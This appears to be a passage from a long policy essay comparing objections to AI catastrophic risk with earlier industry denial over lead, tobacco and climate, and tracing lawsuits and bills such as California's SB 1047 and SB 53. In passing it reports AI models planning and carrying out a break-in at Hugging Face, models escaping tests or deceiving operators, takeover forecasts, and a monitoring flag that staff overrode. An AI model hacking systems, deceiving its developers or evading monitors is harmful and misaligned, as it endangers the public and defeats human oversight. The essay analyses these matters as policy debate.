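Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* answered a similar article by Rosenberg. The writer, Richard Stevens, is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design. He objected that Rosenberg had shifted from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, an ordinary response to distress, and hadn't named a single denialist. He would accept the label "denialist" for someone who said that AI systems never improve, but he thought that applying it to critics in general discredits them before anyone has answered them.

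Skeptics had made a similar complaint in December 2024, when Newton divided them into those who think AI is fake and those who think it is dangerous. Benjamin Riley, a self-described skeptic, replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that Newton had missed the movement's core. Willison (2024), a software developer whom Riley had listed as a technical skeptic, summarized the reply as proposing at least nine groups instead of two. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* added that the industry tends to exclude critics until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore. These critics also worried about harm, though not always the kind Newton meant.

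The label also presupposes a consensus, and there was none on the speed of AI progress. Fortune (March 2025) described a wide gap between the views of company leaders and academics. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge suggested that people optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs building them. A later panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected superintelligence to take much longer than the companies had promised, according to Gizmodo. Someone who doubted the companies' dates in 2025 agreed with the average expert, whether or not that expert's forecast has held up since.

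The term fits a few claims well, such as those made after August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack never happened. Using it for everyone who doubts the case for alarm obscures the difference between doubting a fact and doubting a forecast.

### Did the same people move?

The three dismissals that Newton reported came from three different people, so they show that objections varied, not that anyone retreated from one objection to another. Statements made by the same person over several years are better evidence of retreat.

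Ng comes closest to the pattern in the sequence claim, but his objections came in an odd order. He began with the urgency objection in 2015 and added the feasibility objection in April 2023, when a pause was under discussion. That October he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source software. He added objections to suit new proposals, without having accepted that the danger was near.

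LeCun's emphasis moved the opposite way. In 2019 he and Zador argued that even a very intelligent machine wouldn't want to dominate people. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that existing AI was less intelligent than a cat, an existence objection that concedes less than the 2019 argument. He probably held both views throughout.

Bryson's position has hardly changed. Her September 2026 post links to one she wrote in 2013 and repeats its view that superintelligence, if the word means anything, has been under way since people invented writing. Marcus also kept his doubts about the technology, but he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He never used those doubts to object to action, so it would be unfair to call his anger at OpenAI a retreat.

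Other people changed their conclusions. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, told The New Yorker in 2015 that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, though he already feared that governments would use it to terrorize people. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had thought such systems were 30 to 50 years away or more but no longer believed that. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told a U.S. Senate hearing that July that he had revised his estimate from decades or centuries to years or decades.

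Both men gave up the premise they had doubted and became more worried, as the test of a concession requires. Neither replaced the old objection with a new one. But they had never opposed action the way Ethyl or the tobacco companies did, and they had no product to defend once Hinton had left Google.

*The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) is a less famous but more detailed example. In it, Borretti explains why he went from being optimistic about AI to being extremely concerned. He goes through his old beliefs about economics, alignment, human control and stagnation, explaining why he held each one and what changed his mind. Someone who conceded a premise without becoming more worried ought to be able to give the same sort of account. However, converts are more likely than other people to write such essays, so the essays can't show how often skeptics convert.

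Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Some skeptical arguments don't depend on when it arrives. Nuño Sempere, who runs the forecasting group Sentinel, agreed in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that the risk was important, but objected to estimates as high as 80 percent by 2070. He doubted the long chains of reasoning behind such numbers, and suspected that people were selecting which arguments to develop and spread. He could consistently accept an earlier arrival date and keep both doubts.

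Forecasters worried about AI risk have also revised their predictions in both directions, including the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario described superintelligence arriving in 2027.

- Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, first conceded that progress was "somewhat slower" than the scenario (quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).
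- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later revised that to about 75 percent.
- In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

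The group published its errors and the reasons for each revision, which the tobacco companies never did, though a hostile reader could call the first two steps a retreat.

### Doubts that events have settled

Some of the existence objections were predictions, and several have failed. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so that July, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It. In the Hugging Face attack, AI models planned and carried out the break-in themselves, which contradicted two objections on the 2021 list: that AI can't generate novel plans and that it can't hurt anyone without a body.

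The claim that AI progress had stalled has also proved wrong. Benjamin Todd, who had predicted rapid progress, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

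In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus insisted that skeptics had never denied all gains and that he was claiming diminishing returns, with each advance smaller than those of 2020 to 2022. That claim is more careful than "hitting a wall", but it also fits poorly with the evidence. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, so even the low end is an acceleration.

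METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup. If a doubling is divided that way, AI multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This is strong evidence against the old objection that self-improvement is impossible. People still direct the research, though, and an AI that improves its successors without human help would be a further step.

The remaining doubts concern what happens after capable systems arrive. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions had put it at 1 percent for the whole period to 2070. They misjudged the speed of progress, which is a reason to trust their AI forecasts less, but that doesn't refute this one, because they already thought capable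 AI was likely. They doubted that its misbehavior would grow until people permanently lost power, and the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI eventually detected and contained, is weak evidence on that question.

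## An industry that warns about its own product

When Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, he was on the board of OpenAI, which builds the kind of system he was worried about. In the disputes over lead and tobacco, by contrast, the companies publicly denied the danger.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other researchers. The table lists other warnings from the companies and their leaders. Most appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).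 The January 2026 entry comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and the September 2026 entry from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

| Date | Who | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Elon Musk | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" |
| February 2015 | Altman, ten months before OpenAI's launch | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival |
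| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | AI that matches people at most mental tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" |
| September 2025 | Amodei | There is about a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| January 2026 | Amodei | There is a "real danger" that superhuman AI will do civilization-level damage unless people act quickly and wisely |
| September 2026 | Amodei | In 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet |
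| November 2026 | Anthropic's share filing | All insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident |

These warnings aren't equally strong. Amodei's 25 percent covers any very bad outcome, not only extinction. The share filing also has a legal purpose, because a company selling shares has to tell investors about serious risks, and investors may sue if it doesn't. Cigarette companies had the opposite incentive, since any admission would have helped sick smokers sue them.

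### The lawsuit of November 2026

AI companies' admissions can help their opponents too. On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

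California's unfair competition law lets a court forbid unlawful business practices. The plaintiffs say that developing these models is unlawful because it creates a public nuisance, endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. Their evidence of harm so far is the Hugging Face attack and several smaller incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They argue that "Defendants are not wrong" about future harm, and they rely heavily on the executives' own predictions as evidence of it.

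In the tobacco case, the government had to prove fraud by comparing public statements with private documents, while the AI plaintiffs can show that the companies knew of the danger just by quoting interviews. But an executive's estimate is only an opinion about what may happen, and the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that the danger is real enough to justify stopping an industry. The companies could also say that they warned everyone, much as the tobacco companies argued that smokers had always known the risks. That defense would be weak here because most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm, like nonsmokers breathing other people's smoke, never chose to take the risk.

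Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

### The case that the warnings are strategic

Kayser-Bril (2026) argued in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, that AI companies have found a better tactic than denial. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI companies, he wrote, distract from present harms by pointing to a much larger future one.

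Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. A U.S. government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 discussed AI risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and politicians were worried about discrimination, disinformation and deepfakes. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech that also praised the voluntary rules American companies had drawn up. He wrote that she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

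Other critics suspect commercial motives. A product that might end civilization must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay also read as "a positioning statement".

Regulation can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that the rules Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted would be expensive to follow and would hold back start-ups. Meanwhile, big American companies were lobbying to exempt their general-purpose AI from the strictest European rules. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

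Amodei's essay supports this last charge. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leading company keeps its lead. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes an antitrust suit alleging that the leading companies broke the law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

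### Testing the charge

Musk and Altman warned about AI in 2014 and 2015, when neither was selling an AI model, so nobody invented the fear in 2023 to divert attention from the AI Act. Companies could still have used it for that purpose in 2023. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after the official documents that didn't mention catastrophe and before the speeches that did, may explain the change better than any strategy.

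*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same point about money. It breaks the distraction argument into claims about the effects of extinction talk, such as more hype and investment. For each claim, it examines whether the talk causes the effect and whether the effect would distract anyone from present harms. ChatGPT, for example, could have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

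The EU's AI Act is poor evidence that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. The version adopted in 2024 kept rules on uses such as hiring and policing, and added duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. If such talk affected the text at all, it probably led to more rules.

A company that only wanted to impress investors could also have made safer boasts, such as promising to cure diseases. Amodei makes that promise too, so he doesn't need the warnings to impress investors, and they have now become evidence against his company. If the warnings were a pretense, one might expect people leaving the companies to reveal that nobody inside believed them. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he instead accused it of taking the danger too lightly.

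The strongest objection is that a slowdown would favor the leading companies, but this has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The treaty on CFCs was worth having even though DuPont, which broke with other producers to support it, expected to profit from it. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

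### Do extinction stories distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, from the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits.

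Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms.

The null result is informative because the study was large enough to detect a sizable distraction effect. If each experiment had 3,600 participants in four equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.09 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point.

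But Kayser-Bril's claim concerns politicians, and reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from setting a legislature's agenda over several years. A committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for hiring software. According to the 2026 summary, the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Recent lawsuits suggest that institutions can address present harms and future risks together. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight states alleged that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They asked for penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. In both cases, officials used present harms to argue for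 restricting future systems, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts.

### Industry money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies with tobacco companies on a different point, how they fund academic research. They argued that both industries use the money for four purposes:

- to look socially responsible;
- to influence events and decisions at the universities they fund;
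- to influence which questions individual scientists study;
- to find sympathetic academics whom they can use.

The comparison is useful because a company can affect what the public knows without anyone falsifying a result. It can fund some questions and not others, as the cigarette companies did when they paid for research on causes of cancer other than smoking. The comparison shows a similar method, but not how far that method has distorted AI research. Industry funding could also push research in either direction on AI risk. A company may prefer to fund studies of a future danger that its own engineers could fix, rather than studies of bias in a product it already sells.

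Control over the evidence may matter more than money, as it did when Robert Kehoe's laboratory dominated research on lead. Outside researchers depend on an AI company for access to study how it trains its models or what its agents did during an internal test. The two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack depended on the company in this way.

Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check training as well as finished models and report incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. This would be a real departure from Kehoe's arrangement if the evaluators can publish what the company would rather keep quiet.

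### A divided industry

The AI companies don't have a common position. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), within nine hours on September 12, 2026, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Investors and former officials attacked the call the same day. David Sacks, an investor who had worked for the Trump administration, argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. If the companies didn't slow down voluntarily, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to get rules that suit them.

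The industry's political donations are also divided. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws and supports a single national standard. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

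| Who | On the danger | On slowing down or regulating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei warns of catastrophe | Wants legal limits on speed; rejects a halt |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement | Backs a slowdown and rules for the whole industry; its president helped fund opposition to state laws |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement | Supports the direction of Amodei's plan but says the details need work |
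| SpaceX | Musk warns of "civilization destruction" | Musk says Amodei is right |
| Meta | Zuckerberg accepts concerns about misuse and control | Was not among the four companies that endorsed the slowdown |
| Nvidia | Signed a letter conceding that developers lose control of open models | Opposes a ban on those models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Co-founder Marc Andreessen says AI can't want to kill anyone | Helps fund opposition to state laws |

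Several companies accept the danger and still oppose particular remedies. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He used to reject a slowdown too. He wrote that it made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He dropped this objection about urgency and became more willing to act in response to new evidence, namely AI starting to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack.

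His remaining objection limits his own plan. He says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If the lead is six months, they can gain only six months by themselves, and the rest of that year or two depends on an agreement with China.

The same companies may also use different arguments for different harms, as the tobacco companies did. In a March 2026 trial over whether their platforms were designed to be addictive, experts for Meta and Google's YouTube raised an old kind of attribution objection, arguing that the evidence was too weak to blame the products.

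### Forecasts, and doubters with nothing to sell

Cigarettes had already killed many people when tobacco companies denied that smoking was deadly. Amodei conceded that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He was worried that a more capable swarm might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A 1 percent chance of $300 billion in damage would be an expected loss of $3 billion, enough to justify a good deal of prevention. But there have been no AI takeovers from which to estimate that probability.

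The early case against CFCs was also a forecast, but chemists could measure and correct the reaction rates behind it. AI researchers can measure how often models escape a test or deceive their operators, but they have no equation that turns those figures into a chance of catastrophe. Amodei at least set a date for his forecast. If no swarm can take over the internet by September 2027, he will have been wrong about the timing, unless the slowdown he asked for is the reason.

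Many of the people who doubt such forecasts have no product to protect. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already causing harm. Schneier and Sanders described critics, including Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Umoja Noble and Cathy O'Neil, who had spent years documenting discriminatory software and wanted regulators to concentrate on that. These critics want more regulation of AI companies, so it makes no sense to call their doubts about extinction a defense of the industry. Donald Trump, by contrast, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported, and his administration had declined to pursue large-scale regulation.

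### Which historical inferences survive

In the tobacco dispute, it made sense to trust doubts less when the industry had paid for them. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because many doubters are independent and some of the loudest warnings come from people who could profit from the rules they propose. People should be more cautious about both doubts and warnings when the source has a financial interest.

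People also learned from the tobacco files to assume that companies know their products are worse than they admit. AI companies openly warn that their technology is dangerous in general, so this suspicion applies mainly to particular incidents. OpenAI had warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, but in June 2026 its staff let a test continue after a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity.

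Blood surveys eventually settled the dispute over lead, but measurement may not settle the one over AI. Conclusive evidence of a permanent loss of control might come only when it was too late to act. This makes the industry's old demand for proof of harm even less suitable for AI, but it also leaves the public with no easy way to recognize a false alarm.

The remedies a company supports are still linked to its interests. After Florida asked the court to restrict OpenAI, a spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models and wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The CFC producers said much the same in 1986, when they feared that the United States would regulate them but not their foreign competitors.

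## What the historical record predicts for the AI debate

Five events from the disputes over lead, tobacco, ozone and climate suggest how people will argue over AI. Think tanks attacked climate policy most when the Waxman-Markey bill neared a vote. Thomas Midgley blamed careless workers after the deaths at the leaded gasoline plants. The tobacco companies had a separate denial for each harm. DuPont came to support a treaty when regulation promised a market for its substitutes. The EPA went back to disputing climate science after a change of president.

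| Prediction | Sign to look for | If objections follow a sequence | If they form a repertoire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and futility arguments surge as a bill nears a vote | Their share of all objections rises before the vote and falls after it | They rise once earlier objections fail, and stay high | They rise and fall with the calendar |
| Attribution disputes follow incidents | More claims that something other than the AI system was to blame | They shrink with each incident | They return after every incident |
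| Objections restart with each new kind of harm | Speakers who accept one harm deny the next | They start again from the existence objection | All kinds appear together |
| Companies that can sell a remedy break ranks | A company backs a rule that its trade association opposes | No difference | No difference |
| Settled doubts return when power changes hands | Officials revive claims that their predecessors had dropped | Seldom | Often |

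All five predictions are about what people will say. They can't show whether the risk is real, because false alarms meet the same objections.

The return of settled doubts separates the two views most clearly, because objections that go back to an earlier stage after an election are hardly following a sequence. The prediction about votes could come true simply because nobody discusses the cost of a bill before there is one, so the share of objections matters more than their number. Checking the predictions against 2025 and 2026 can refute them but does little to confirm them, because anyone doing so already knows how those fights went.

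### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to follow safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month and asked a group of experts for a policy framework. In September 2025 he signed its successor, SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state.

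The 2024 entries in the table come from five documents:

- Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), from a tech industry association;
- a coalition letter led by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce;
- NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from venture capitalists;
- an August article in which CalChamber (2024) quoted a statement by critics of the bill;
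- U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

The 2025 entries come from two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Date | Stage | Who objected | Objection | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2024 | SB 1047 in a Senate committee | Chamber of Progress | It will limit competition and slow innovation | Feasibility |
| March 26, 2024 | Same committee | CalChamber coalition | The federal government is already dealing with the issue | None (who should act) |
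| August 6, 2024 | Assembly committee on spending | NVCA | It will harm the economy and American leadership in AI | Feasibility |
| August 9, 2024 | Under three weeks before the final vote | Critics quoted by CalChamber | The benefits are "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" | Existence |
| August 22, 2024 | A week before the final vote | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | The requirements are "premature" | Urgency |
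| July 16, 2025 | SB 53 in an Assembly committee | Critics summarized by the committee | The evidence is too limited, and early safeguards could stifle innovation | Urgency and feasibility |
| September 11, 2025 | Last days of the session | CalChamber and two other trade groups | The rules depend on a developer's size instead of a model's risk, and the fines are too high | Feasibility |

Objections about cost were present in March 2024, and the claim that the benefits were hypothetical came in August, which is roughly the reverse of the claimed order. But there are too few letters to show whether cost arguments surged before the vote or simply continued.

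CalChamber appears to have retreated, but its change in language also suited its argument. In August 2024 it publicized a statement that called SB 1047's benefits hypothetical, and by September 2025 it was writing with two other trade groups about the "very real risks" of some models. The groups were arguing that SB 53 should also cover small developers, which they described as the position they had taken on SB 1047, and acknowledging the risk helped them make that case. CalChamber had also told legislators in March 2024, before it publicized the August statement, that it shared the goal of safe AI.

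The bill also changed. In July the committee added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030. By September, to meet opponents' concerns, legislators had dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The trade groups still wanted amendments and complained that a paperwork error could cost $1 million. An opponent who stops objecting to audits after legislators remove them hasn't retreated, so a fair count requires recording which version of the bill each objection addressed.

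*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom consulted, recommended that AI companies disclose their internal risk assessments, because cigarette companies had hidden theirs. It also said that disclosure was not enough and that someone independent had to check the companies' claims. SB 53 kept the disclosure requirement but dropped the independent audits.

Anthropic supported the bill and, in a letter to legislators, replied to two of the objections. It agreed that federal rules would be better but said that AI development wouldn't pause until Washington acted. It also said that the bill would write into law what the leading companies already did, so that none could gain an advantage by cutting back on safety. This partly fits the prediction that companies will break ranks. But DuPont had a substitute to sell, whereas Anthropic's advantage was that a rule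 matching its own practice would cost it little.

### Asking for more evidence

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it wasn't based on "empirical evidence and science", though he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares such demands with the tactics of earlier industries. It prints three unlabeled quotations and invites readers to guess the sources. They came from a cancer doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, the climate skeptic Fred Singer in 1990, and a 2024 letter against SB 1047 by Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues.

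The similarity of the quotations shows only that people ask for evidence in similar words whether or not the danger is real. In 1976, for example, skeptics who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine until there was clearer evidence of a pandemic turned out to be right.

The paper argues more convincingly that a demand for evidence is a poor reason to reject rules that produce evidence. If legislators don't know how dangerous a model is, they have a reason not to ban it, but also a reason to make its developer publish test results. The Kehoe rule for leaded gasoline worked so well for the industry because nobody had to produce the missing data.

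Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the seventeen people who signed a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't list. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later helped lead the California group that recommended disclosure and incident reporting, so she supported some rules despite a commercial interest.

California's definition of an incident will affect later disputes about attribution. The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted a loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or property damage. The September version removed property damage from that category, but separately counted catastrophes and certain cases of deception. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so a similar attack would probably count only if the models had also deceived their developer. When an incident goes unreported,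 outsiders have to argue about its cause using only what the company chooses to release.

### New York, Brussels and Washington

New York's RAISE Act resembled SB 53 but gave developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The version both houses passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That November, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the political committee Leading the Future announced it would oppose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his race for Congress. It argued that state laws like his would slow American companies and help China. This feasibility objection came when the bill was closest to becoming law, as predicted. Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to much lower fines.

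The biggest fight over the European Union's AI Act came after the vote to pass it. The act became law in 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European executives asked for a two-year pause. In November, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, because the technical standards weren't ready. Civil society groups replied that people would go unprotected in the meantime.

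This urgency objection had some force, since a company can't easily follow a standard that doesn't exist. It also came last, as the sequence claim predicts, but the legislative calendar explains the timing just as well, because asking for more time is one of the few objections left once a law has passed. Opponents had used the same law differently in California the year before, when NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that some of the bill's mandates went beyond even Europe's.

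The American fight over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is about who should act. CalChamber's coalition had already argued in March 2024 that it should be the federal government, not the states. The argument has a reasonable basis, since companies would find it hard to follow fifty different sets of rules, but Congress had no rules to replace them.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state's laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's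 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. States would stop enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years, and the leading AI companies would undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

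The safety group raised a feasibility objection but wanted more regulation, so a study that treated everyone who opposed a bill as an opponent of action would misclassify it. The compromise also lets observers test groups that say they want one national standard. AI companies and trade groups that object to state laws can show good faith by supporting a federal law with real duties, as DuPont did by supporting a treaty on CFCs.

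St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that, as of mid-September, Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation. The prediction about cost arguments therefore can't be checked against a federal vote.

The prediction about changes of power has some support. Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser, called rules on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist" when discussing the new Trump administration's priorities. Researchers had been documenting discriminatory software for years. By then many industry leaders had accepted that AI could be catastrophic, so some people were denying that one harm existed while others conceded a different one, as the tobacco companies did.

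The elections of November 2026 changed Congress in the other direction. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected new members to want "heavy-handed" regulation and the president to veto it. He called for light rules that would address the main concerns without holding back innovation. He was arguing about the remedy, and the prediction will fail if his side keeps doing so in 2027 and does not return to denying the problem.

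### The missing study

A study of how objections to AI risk change over time would start with a taxonomy. Yampolskiy sorted objections by subject into priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The five kinds of objection would work better for testing whether objections follow a sequence, with extra categories for attacks on the messenger and arguments about who should act. Coders would also record which harm and which remedy the speaker meant, and whether the speaker asserted the objection or only raised it as an "even if".

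The texts would include letters to legislators, testimony, floor speeches, advertisements and comments to agencies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) showed in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that collecting such texts is practical, gathering 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI and analyzing 2,664 of them. Two of their choices would not suit this study. They dropped comments shorter than two pages, though a one-page letter can hold several objections. They also kept only proposals that had led to a government response, but a study of delay needs the proposals that failed.

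Their central finding was that, among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This suggests also recording what evidence people cite when they change their objections. If new evidence prompted the change, they should be citing something new.

Coders have to look for the claim, however it is worded, because searching for particular phrases would miss a lot. *INDRA* (2026) describes an AI tool for searching the archives of the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries. The phrase "climate science" never appeared in about 1,800 fossil fuel industry magazines. In its employee newsletter, Exxon called computer models "too simplistic" and used the phrase "sound science" instead. Company magazines are also worth including because they show what a company tells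 its staff.

Coders shouldn't know when a text was written or who wrote it, since coders who expect a retreat will tend to find one. Removing the date isn't enough, because a mention of GPT-4 also reveals the year. The researchers should ask coders to guess the date afterward, and if the guesses are accurate, the blinding has failed. An earlier study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), examined 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings for signs of industry influence. That method is good for finding themes but not for counting changes.

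The panel should consist of everyone who wrote or testified about a bill, such as SB 1047, whichever side they took. Researchers would then follow them for several years. Choosing people before anyone knows how they will change avoids the selection problem in the study of the three Swedes. Software could help find the people who wrote or testified, but researchers would have to check the list. The program that Tran and colleagues used found 90 percent of the sentences that cited evidence but only 65 percent of authors' affiliations.

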